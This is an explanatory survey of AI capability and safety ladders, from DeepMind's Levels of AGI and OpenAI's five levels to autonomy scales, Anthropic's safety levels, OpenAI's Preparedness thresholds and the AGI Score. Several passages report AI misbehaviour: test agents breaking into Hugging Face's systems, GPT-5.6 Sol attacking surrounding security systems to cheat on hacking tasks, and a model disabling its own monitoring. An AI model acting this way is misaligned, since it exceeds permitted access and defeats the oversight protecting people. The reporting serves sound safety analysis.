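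Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of generality leaves important questions open, but the questions they list concern which systems qualify for the general column, not whether there should be more columns. They expect systems at the top level to be more general. A system that could do something no person can do, such as communicate with animals, would automatically outperform everyone at it. A superintelligence might therefore have a wider range of abilities than an AGI at a lower level, but both would still be in the general column.

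### Potential and everyday performance

DALL-E 2 could also do more than most people could get it to do. Morris and colleagues considered it an Expert in theory, but no higher, because it made mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers and producing unreadable text. In practice, they thought it might be only Competent, because most users had trouble writing prompts that brought out its best work. They cite studies of users who struggled with this, and online marketplaces where skilled users sold their prompts.

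The gap creates some tension between two of the principles, since judging potential seems to favour the Expert rating and ecological validity the Competent one. The researchers conclude from the example that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use, not under ideal conditions.

The principles are compatible if "potential" means only that a system doesn't need to be on the market. Banning DALL-E 2 would then not change its level, but an awkward interface could lower it. This reading fits the researchers' reasons for the principle about potential, but not their table, which lists DALL-E 2 under Expert.

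The more useful rating depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to give an image generator to all its staff needs to know how well ordinary users do with it. Someone worried about forged photographs needs to know what the most skilled user can make, because a single skilled forger can do a lot of damage. A ladder could serve both purposes by giving each system two levels, one for how it performs with typical users and one for how it performs with experts.

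### Placements since 2023

None of the original researchers appears to have placed a 2026 system in the matrix. Todd notes that even the 2025 revision treated Emerging AGI as achieved and Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

The nearest thing to an update is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June. Legg and Allan Dafoe, who both worked on the matrix, are among its co-authors. The report uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", which implies that the best models of the time were still Emerging AGIs. However, it names no model and gives no test results to support this judgement, and it came out three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

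The report also sets a somewhat different standard for AGI. Genewein and colleagues describe it as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and elsewhere as roughly the median performance of today's humans. In the matrix, a Competent system must match the median *skilled* adult. The difference is small for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as holding a conversation, but large for programming. A system could therefore be an AGI by the 2026 report's wording without reaching Competent AGI in the matrix.

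The two papers also differ on how to classify a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks without surpassing them. In the matrix, it would be an Expert or Exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, although they reserve the abbreviation "ASI" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts.

Legg has also used a simpler scale of minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

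On this scale, the step from minimal to full AGI adds harder tasks, while a step up the matrix requires a system to do the same tasks better. A system could reach Expert AGI by doing most ordinary professional work better than nine in ten professionals, yet fall short of full AGI because it could not come up with a new scientific theory.

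## OpenAI's five levels and other company roadmaps

Google DeepMind's researchers published their ladder in a paper that gave reasons for each choice, whereas OpenAI's reached the public through the press. At a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, OpenAI's leaders presented five levels for tracking progress towards AI that outperforms people: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. Bloomberg described the levels two days later, with details from an OpenAI spokesperson, in a report carried by Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024). The executives and other senior leaders who had drawn up the levels considered them a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments.

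At the meeting, they placed OpenAI at level 1, "on the cusp" of level 2. They also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that they thought showed some human-like reasoning.

### Five one-line definitions

OpenAI defines each level in one line, and people outside the company know these definitions mainly through Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg reproduced an OpenAI document that lists them, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats the list. The text of Bloomberg's article, which NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* carries in full, describes the levels slightly differently.

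| Level | Line in OpenAI's document | Description in Bloomberg's article | What the level names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can converse with people | An ability |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | An ability |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user | A way of operating |
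| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | A result |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | A social role |

The two versions classify some systems differently. A program that books a restaurant table is an Agent under OpenAI's wording because it takes an action, but not if an Agent must be able to work for several days. A search engine that finds an old patent for an engineer aids in invention but doesn't come up with anything new.

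Only level 2 has a clear reference group, and even there it is unclear which problems are "basic" or whether the doctorate must be in the relevant subject. None of the definitions includes a success rate or a range of tasks. Axios commented that AI companies might just be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since human-level problem-solving could be as hard to pin down as AGI.

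### What each step adds

Testers can measure the abilities at levels 1 and 2 by setting questions and marking the answers. Level 3 is harder to test this way because it depends partly on how people set a system up. Suppose two companies use the same model, one to draft emails and the other to send them and deal with the replies for a week. Only the second company has an Agent. Working for days does take extra ability, since a system must keep track of its goal and recover from its mistakes. But level 3 combines that ability with autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade separately.

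Whether a system has reached level 4 depends on what people already know. Working out the structure of DNA would have been a great discovery in 1940, but the answer is now in textbooks. The result also has to be correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). New mathematics of this kind meets even the stricter description of an Innovator if innovation in one field is enough, which the definition doesn't specify.

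Organisations sign contracts, employ people and answer to courts, so a system could fill the role at level 5 only if the law and its customers allowed it to. Judging systems by their potential rather than their deployment, as Morris and colleagues do, would avoid this problem. It would still be unclear whether level 5 requires a system to do the work of, say, a corner shop or an airline.

The levels don't include AGI, as Sharon Goldman pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). She wondered whether it would arrive at level 4, level 5 or a later level 6. The Decoder matched the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter to level 5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. He saw this as a reason to use the levels, because they could show progress without a yes-or-no verdict on AGI, a term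 he considered "very sloppy", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025).

### Do the upper levels describe superintelligence?

One objection to the scheme is that its upper levels describe superintelligence, not human-level AI. It draws on Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: a mind like a person's but much faster, a mind that thinks far better than any person, and a system that gains its advantage by combining many lesser minds. A Reasoner solves problems faster than someone with a doctorate, so even level 2 might qualify on speed. An Innovator that made discoveries beyond human reach would think better than people do. A system that ran an organisation through many cooperating parts would be a collective superintelligence.

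However, the definitions do not require this much. People often invent things, so an AI system can invent something without surpassing the best human inventors. Many taxi firms and grocery shops run without anyone with a doctorate. A system could do all the work of a taxi firm and still be worse than most people at writing, mathematics or medicine.

The objection is more convincing for large organisations. No individual could do all the work of a drug company, which needs chemists, doctors, lawyers and accountants. A system that did all of it would have a wider range of skills than any person, even if the best chemists were still better at chemistry. Whether it would be a superintelligence depends on the definition, and matching the drug company might not meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI. Level 5 covers both the taxi firm and the drug company, so reaching it would not show whether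 a system is superintelligent.

### From levels to research interns

In September 2024, soon after the levels became public, Altman used them to describe OpenAI's progress. The company had just released a preview of o1, a model that plans its approach before it answers. Altman said that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He added that the move had taken a while, but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had expected a longer wait: according to The Decoder's July article, he thought AI would not act reliably until GPT-6, two generations away.

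By July 2026 Altman was dividing progress into three waves. 茄子's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an interview, lists them as chatbots, coding agents and persistent agents. A persistent agent works on its own over a long period, rather like a colleague, which is close to Bloomberg's description of level 3. The waves are kinds of product. Reasoning isn't one of them, presumably because customers buy chatbots or agents that reason, not reasoning by itself.

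The yes-or-no question of whether AGI has been reached has also returned. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's dated goals are narrower and concern its own research. In autumn 2025 it announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI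 systems act as people intend) under human supervision.

An intern works on tasks someone else has defined, while a researcher is expected to advance the field, which usually involves deciding what to try. On OpenAI's 2024 scale, moving from intern to researcher would be a step from Agent to Innovator within one profession.

The larger aim behind both goals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, much as in Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that this had become OpenAI's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its September post that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026).

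### How often the agents succeed

The definition of a research intern doesn't include a success rate, but OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents succeed. For the September post, it took a random sample of conversations from January to July (2% of them, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*). An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

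Success rates generally rose over the period, though the agents often needed help. In the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In November OpenAI published a second set of estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), this time for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

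| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results don't contradict the claim about the intern, since an intern works under direction and may need help. But they show why a success rate would be useful. In October the agents did worse on the longer tasks, and the definition includes tasks of a few days, which are longer still. A system that finished one in ten of these tasks and one that finished nine in ten could both be said to "carry out" tasks of that length.

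Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed without help an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for users.

An overall success rate therefore depends on what researchers choose to delegate. Agents given equal numbers of these two kinds of task would finish 52% of them. With nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, the same agents would finish about 74%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise since March could come from better choices of task. Conversely, if researchers trust better agents with harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

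The amount of work agents do is easier to count but less informative, because an agent that spent a whole day on a useless experiment would add to the total. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, but the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

### Other companies' roadmaps

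The Chinese technology company Alibaba has a roadmap that leads explicitly to superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages in a September 2025 speech. In the first, AI learns from people and becomes broadly intelligent. In the second, it acts on its own to assist them, and in the third, it improves itself and surpasses them. Wu said AI was then in the second stage, and he described AGI as a starting point, not the final goal.

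Alibaba's second stage is broad enough to include both a simple coding assistant and a system that runs a company, which are at least two levels apart on OpenAI's ladder. The third stage combines a method (self-improvement) with an outcome (surpassing people), though a system could achieve either without the other.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a single level of capability instead of a series of stages. In an October 2024 essay, he defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It could also run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

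Amodei's description of powerful AI includes parts of several OpenAI levels, such as a Reasoner's problem-solving and an Agent's independence, but a system has to meet all the conditions to qualify. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's one-line definitions, and people could check some of them separately. But a system that met every condition except the one about long tasks would not count as powerful AI, and the definition has no term for a system that falls just short.

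Anthropic, like OpenAI, publishes figures on its own research. The Rundown AI reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentages weight tasks by the time people would spend on them and rely partly on Claude's own ratings.

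Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators, so the lower figure does not mean that Anthropic's agents are worse. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally long tasks and delegates ten to agents, which complete eight without help. The agents have succeeded at 80% of the delegated tasks but done only 8% of the laboratory's work.

### Planning and measuring

A company can plan with a roadmap even if its stages are vague. Altman said in the July 2026 interview that OpenAI had given up Sora, its video generator, to move computing power and staff into coding agents. He had to judge that agents mattered more than video, but he did not need to know whether the agents had reached level 3.

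Roadmaps also influence investors. OpenAI planned to show them the five levels. Goldman suggested that being close to level 2 made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. She also noted that OpenAI had a commercial interest in when it declared AGI, because its agreement with Microsoft covered only technology from before that point.

Stages also shape what the public expects, sometimes wrongly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how little daily life changed when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, even though people had discussed that milestone for decades.

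A measurement is useful only if it could show a bad result for the company. OpenAI chose a research intern as its goal, defined the term and judged that it had met the goal. It did not state a success rate that could have shown otherwise. Its task-completion figures are better evidence, because they could have fallen and because OpenAI published low results alongside high ones.

Outside assessors can provide another check. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

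Clear definitions will matter more if stages start to restrict what companies may do. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Rival laboratories could not enforce such an agreement with one-line definitions like those of 2024, because each could decide for itself whether it had reached the next step.

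## Levels of autonomy and safety levels

Autonomy levels and safety levels are easy to mistake for capability rankings, but neither measures how capable a system is overall. Autonomy levels grade how a person and a machine divide a task. Safety levels set out the precautions a developer should take once its system can do something dangerous.

### The driving levels

The best-known autonomy levels are for cars. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels by how the driving is divided between the human and the car.

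| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Person | Person | Person | |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
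| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever an ordinary driver could drive |

The manufacturer states the conditions for each feature, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. A Level 4 taxi might drive itself only in one city and never in snow. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so a car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 once its driver switches the feature off.

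The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, not how well the feature drives, and no driving test is involved. A shuttle that drives slowly around a dry car park with nobody at the wheel is at Level 4. A motorway system that copes with heavy rain and lane closures is at Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to keep watching the road, though it may drive much better than the shuttle. No level specifies a crash rate, although higher levels do imply some ability, because a Level 4 car has to reach safety without help and a Level 5 car has to cope with a very wide range of conditions.

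### Autonomy levels for AI

Morris and colleagues published a similar scale alongside their Levels of AGI matrix. It describes six ways people can work with AI. The last column of the table uses the matrix's levels to show how capable the researchers thought an AI system would need to be before people were likely to use it successfully in each way.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
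|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2. AI as a Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. AI as a Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
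| 4. AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5. AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself | Virtuoso AGI (the level later renamed "Exceptional") or superintelligence |

"Expert" is confusingly the name of both an autonomy level and a performance level.

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to reach the same autonomy level. This is because a general system may perform far above its overall level on a few tasks, and people can give it more independence on those.

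Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" autonomy. They mean that a more capable system gives people more ways to use it, though they need not choose the most autonomous one. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will still need manually driven cars for lessons, driving tests, driving for pleasure, and weather that blinds the sensors. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and let it act alone in one department but not in another.

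The last column is a forecast, and developers can offer a system with more autonomy than forecast. In 2023 the researchers listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Unless Astra is a Virtuoso AGI, either these agents need more human help than "always-on" suggests or this kind of product arrived at a lower level of capability than the researchers expected.

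Later schemes were designed for agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels into an autonomy scale, with separate scales for generality, goal complexity and efficacy (the agent's effect on its surroundings). A system at the lowest level of autonomy can do only what is dictated by the person or organisation it acts for. They want these grades so that oversight can match an agent's independence. An agent that follows a fixed workflow may need little supervision, while one that chooses its own actions may need rigorous testing and monitoring. They grade a model together with its set-up, for example Claude 3.5 Sonnet "with tool use", since the same model without tools could do less by itself.

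In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who directs the agent throughout. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent takes the lead, and an approver steps in only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck. At the highest level the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off. The scale of Morris and colleagues also uses the term "consultant", but for the AI rather than the user.

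A highly capable model can be used with very little autonomy. For example, a law firm might use one of the world's strongest models only to correct spelling, with a lawyer accepting or rejecting each correction. Morris and colleagues would class the model as a Tool, and Feng and colleagues would class the lawyer as an operator. Both schemes would therefore assign a very low level of autonomy, even though the model could also draft a contract or write software.

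In the second, a crude email filter runs every night and permanently deletes whatever it classifies as spam, and nobody checks its decisions. Feng and colleagues' scheme would put it at the highest level, because the user is at most an observer. The filter is harder to place on Morris and colleagues' scale. It is fully autonomous, which fits Level 5, but they assume that a Level 5 system behaves as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when appropriate. The filter does neither. Unlike Feng and colleagues' levels, their scale describes only arrangements that could work well.

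The filter may also do more damage than the law firm's model. The lawyer can catch a wrong correction before it goes out, but nobody will notice a deleted hospital appointment until the patient misses it.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Safety levels are based on possible harms. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 and modelled them on biosafety levels, which set containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The first version matched levels of capability to the protections they required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The leading models of 2023 were at ASL-2.

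Since then Anthropic has moved away from a single ladder. In October 2024 it redefined "ASL" to mean a set of safeguards rather than a class of models, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define each level before building models at the level below. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, and the two dangers call for different protections.

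In the current version, which took effect in July 2026, ASLs describe only the protections on existing models. Four separate thresholds replace the higher levels.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A system can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3: filters on dangerous uses, special access for trusted users, constant testing for ways around the filters, and security controls |
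| New chemical or biological weapons | A system can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply such protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detecting and responding to these threats |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | People rely heavily on a system that has wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act alone and deceive | Publish its abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular risk reports |
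| Automated research | A system can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test the system's alignment, and get an outside review |

The third threshold depends partly on how people use a model. A model could cross it without new training if a company gave it access to more sensitive systems and came to rely on it.

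The fourth threshold has been hard to define. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple the computing power they use and triple the efficiency of their methods, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), not 18. This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The July revision also excludes cases where AI speeds up research just enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady overall pace would not show that.

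The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic does commit to delaying a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The strongest response therefore depends on competitors' progress as well as the model's capabilities.

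### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI was still applying this version in autumn 2026 but had announced plans to extend it.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
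| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

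Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for that level, it must halt further development.

The actions required at a given threshold also differ between abilities. A High rating in cybersecurity requires protections against misuse by customers and against misaligned behaviour by the model when it is used inside OpenAI. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, mainly to allow time for larger investments before the model reaches Critical.

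OpenAI tracks an ability only if it sees a plausible way for that ability to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be one that older tools could not cause in the same way and that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Translation and essay-writing don't meet these criteria, so a model could improve enormously at both without changing its rating.

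Most capability ladders compare an AI system with people, but the weapons thresholds compare people who have the system with people who don't. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold for new weapons. Fixing the year matters because, if developers compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model appearing to add much.

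### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Its earlier models had reached no higher than High. Although the evidence was preliminary, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all of its use as an agent, and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

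The precautions slowed development and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these projects were still on hold eleven days later, and that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the amount it was checking. Some of the delay came from a separate incident rather than the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

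By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially limited its advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

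Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is open to argument. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. That is consistent with the rule if the controls it drew up in August counted as such safeguards, or if the rule applies only once a model has definitely reached Critical, both of which OpenAI judged for itself.

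OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It gave the model four tests of laboratory knowledge and reports that three results were above its warning thresholds. One of the three exceeded its threshold of 80% only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score from 63% to 90%. Astra had been trained to refuse dangerous requests and had declined many of the questions.

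Counting a model's refusals as successes gives a deliberately high estimate of its capability. This suits a safety threshold, which concerns how capable the model might be if someone got past its refusals. A capability ladder would not normally count refusals this way, since a system that declines to answer has not shown that it can. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies might change the rating.

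Anthropic met the same problem in February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective.

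This caution can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some work by people defending their own systems, for example. The developer has to weigh these interruptions against the harm an undetected ability could do, which may be far greater.

### One ability at a time

OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. It does not combine these ratings into an overall level, and does not need to, because each rating leads to its own precautions.

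Suppose one model can design biological viruses but cannot hack, and another can hack but knows no biology. A capability ladder covering both abilities would need a rule for combining them to rank the two models. A safety scheme can leave the models unranked and require laboratory-related safeguards for the first and cybersecurity safeguards for the second.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together, rating Astra High in self-improvement and Sol below that level. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The precautions OpenAI must take therefore differ between the two models only for self-improvement.

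Even when Anthropic had a single series of levels, they tracked dangerous abilities rather than general capability. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 policy could require ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could either help with weapons of mass destruction or do research autonomously. One such ability was enough, whereas a level in the Levels of AGI matrix requires a given performance on most tasks. A narrow model that could design such weapons might therefore have needed ASL-3 safeguards even if a much more versatile assistant stayed at ASL-2.

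A high rating does not show that a released model is more dangerous, because the rating concerns what the model could do without safeguards, and the danger also depends on what the model tends to do. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the better hacker. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that a model that doesn't fail in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

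Capabilities that are rated separately can still interact. A model with strong hacking skills might disable the monitoring that protects against its other dangerous abilities, especially if it could carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI studies this capacity for long, undirected action as "long-range autonomy". Autonomy in this sense is a capability, so a model could have a great deal of it even if it were used only to check spelling.

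## Scoring a system ability by ability

OpenAI and Anthropic rate dangerous abilities one at a time because each ability calls for its own precautions. Three schemes from 2025 and 2026 also rate abilities separately, but they cover human abilities in general, from reading to social understanding. Each produces a capability profile, and one also adds the scores into a total.

### The AGI Score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and 31 other researchers define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They took their list of abilities from psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

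These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. It draws on over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities behind people's scores on many tests. Suppose psychologists test a thousand people on rhyming, telling similar sounds apart and mentally rotating shapes. If the people who rhyme well also tend to be good at telling sounds apart, but are only slightly better than average at rotating shapes, the analysis will group the two sound tests under one ability. Almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory,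 explicitly or implicitly.

The researchers adapted it into ten components worth 10 points each. They call a system's total its AGI Score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
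| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
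| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each component's points are split among narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 4 points for induction (working out the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the point for adapting.

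The researchers describe the tasks and give examples but don't set fixed questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. The researchers usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, since a dataset rarely covers a whole ability. Because a developer may have trained its model on the test questions, they also advise graders to try reworded or different ones. Without a fixed test, the definition should outlast individual benchmarks, but two careful graders could give the same system different totals, which the researchers accept.

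The scores in the table are from 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed no score for any newer model. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with the right harness, especially on memory, but did not score it.

Even an up-to-date total could not show how far a system had surpassed people. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor that proved famous theorems would get no more. The researchers say 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, so a typical graduate, who may have forgotten calculus or be unable to keep a beat, would presumably fall short.

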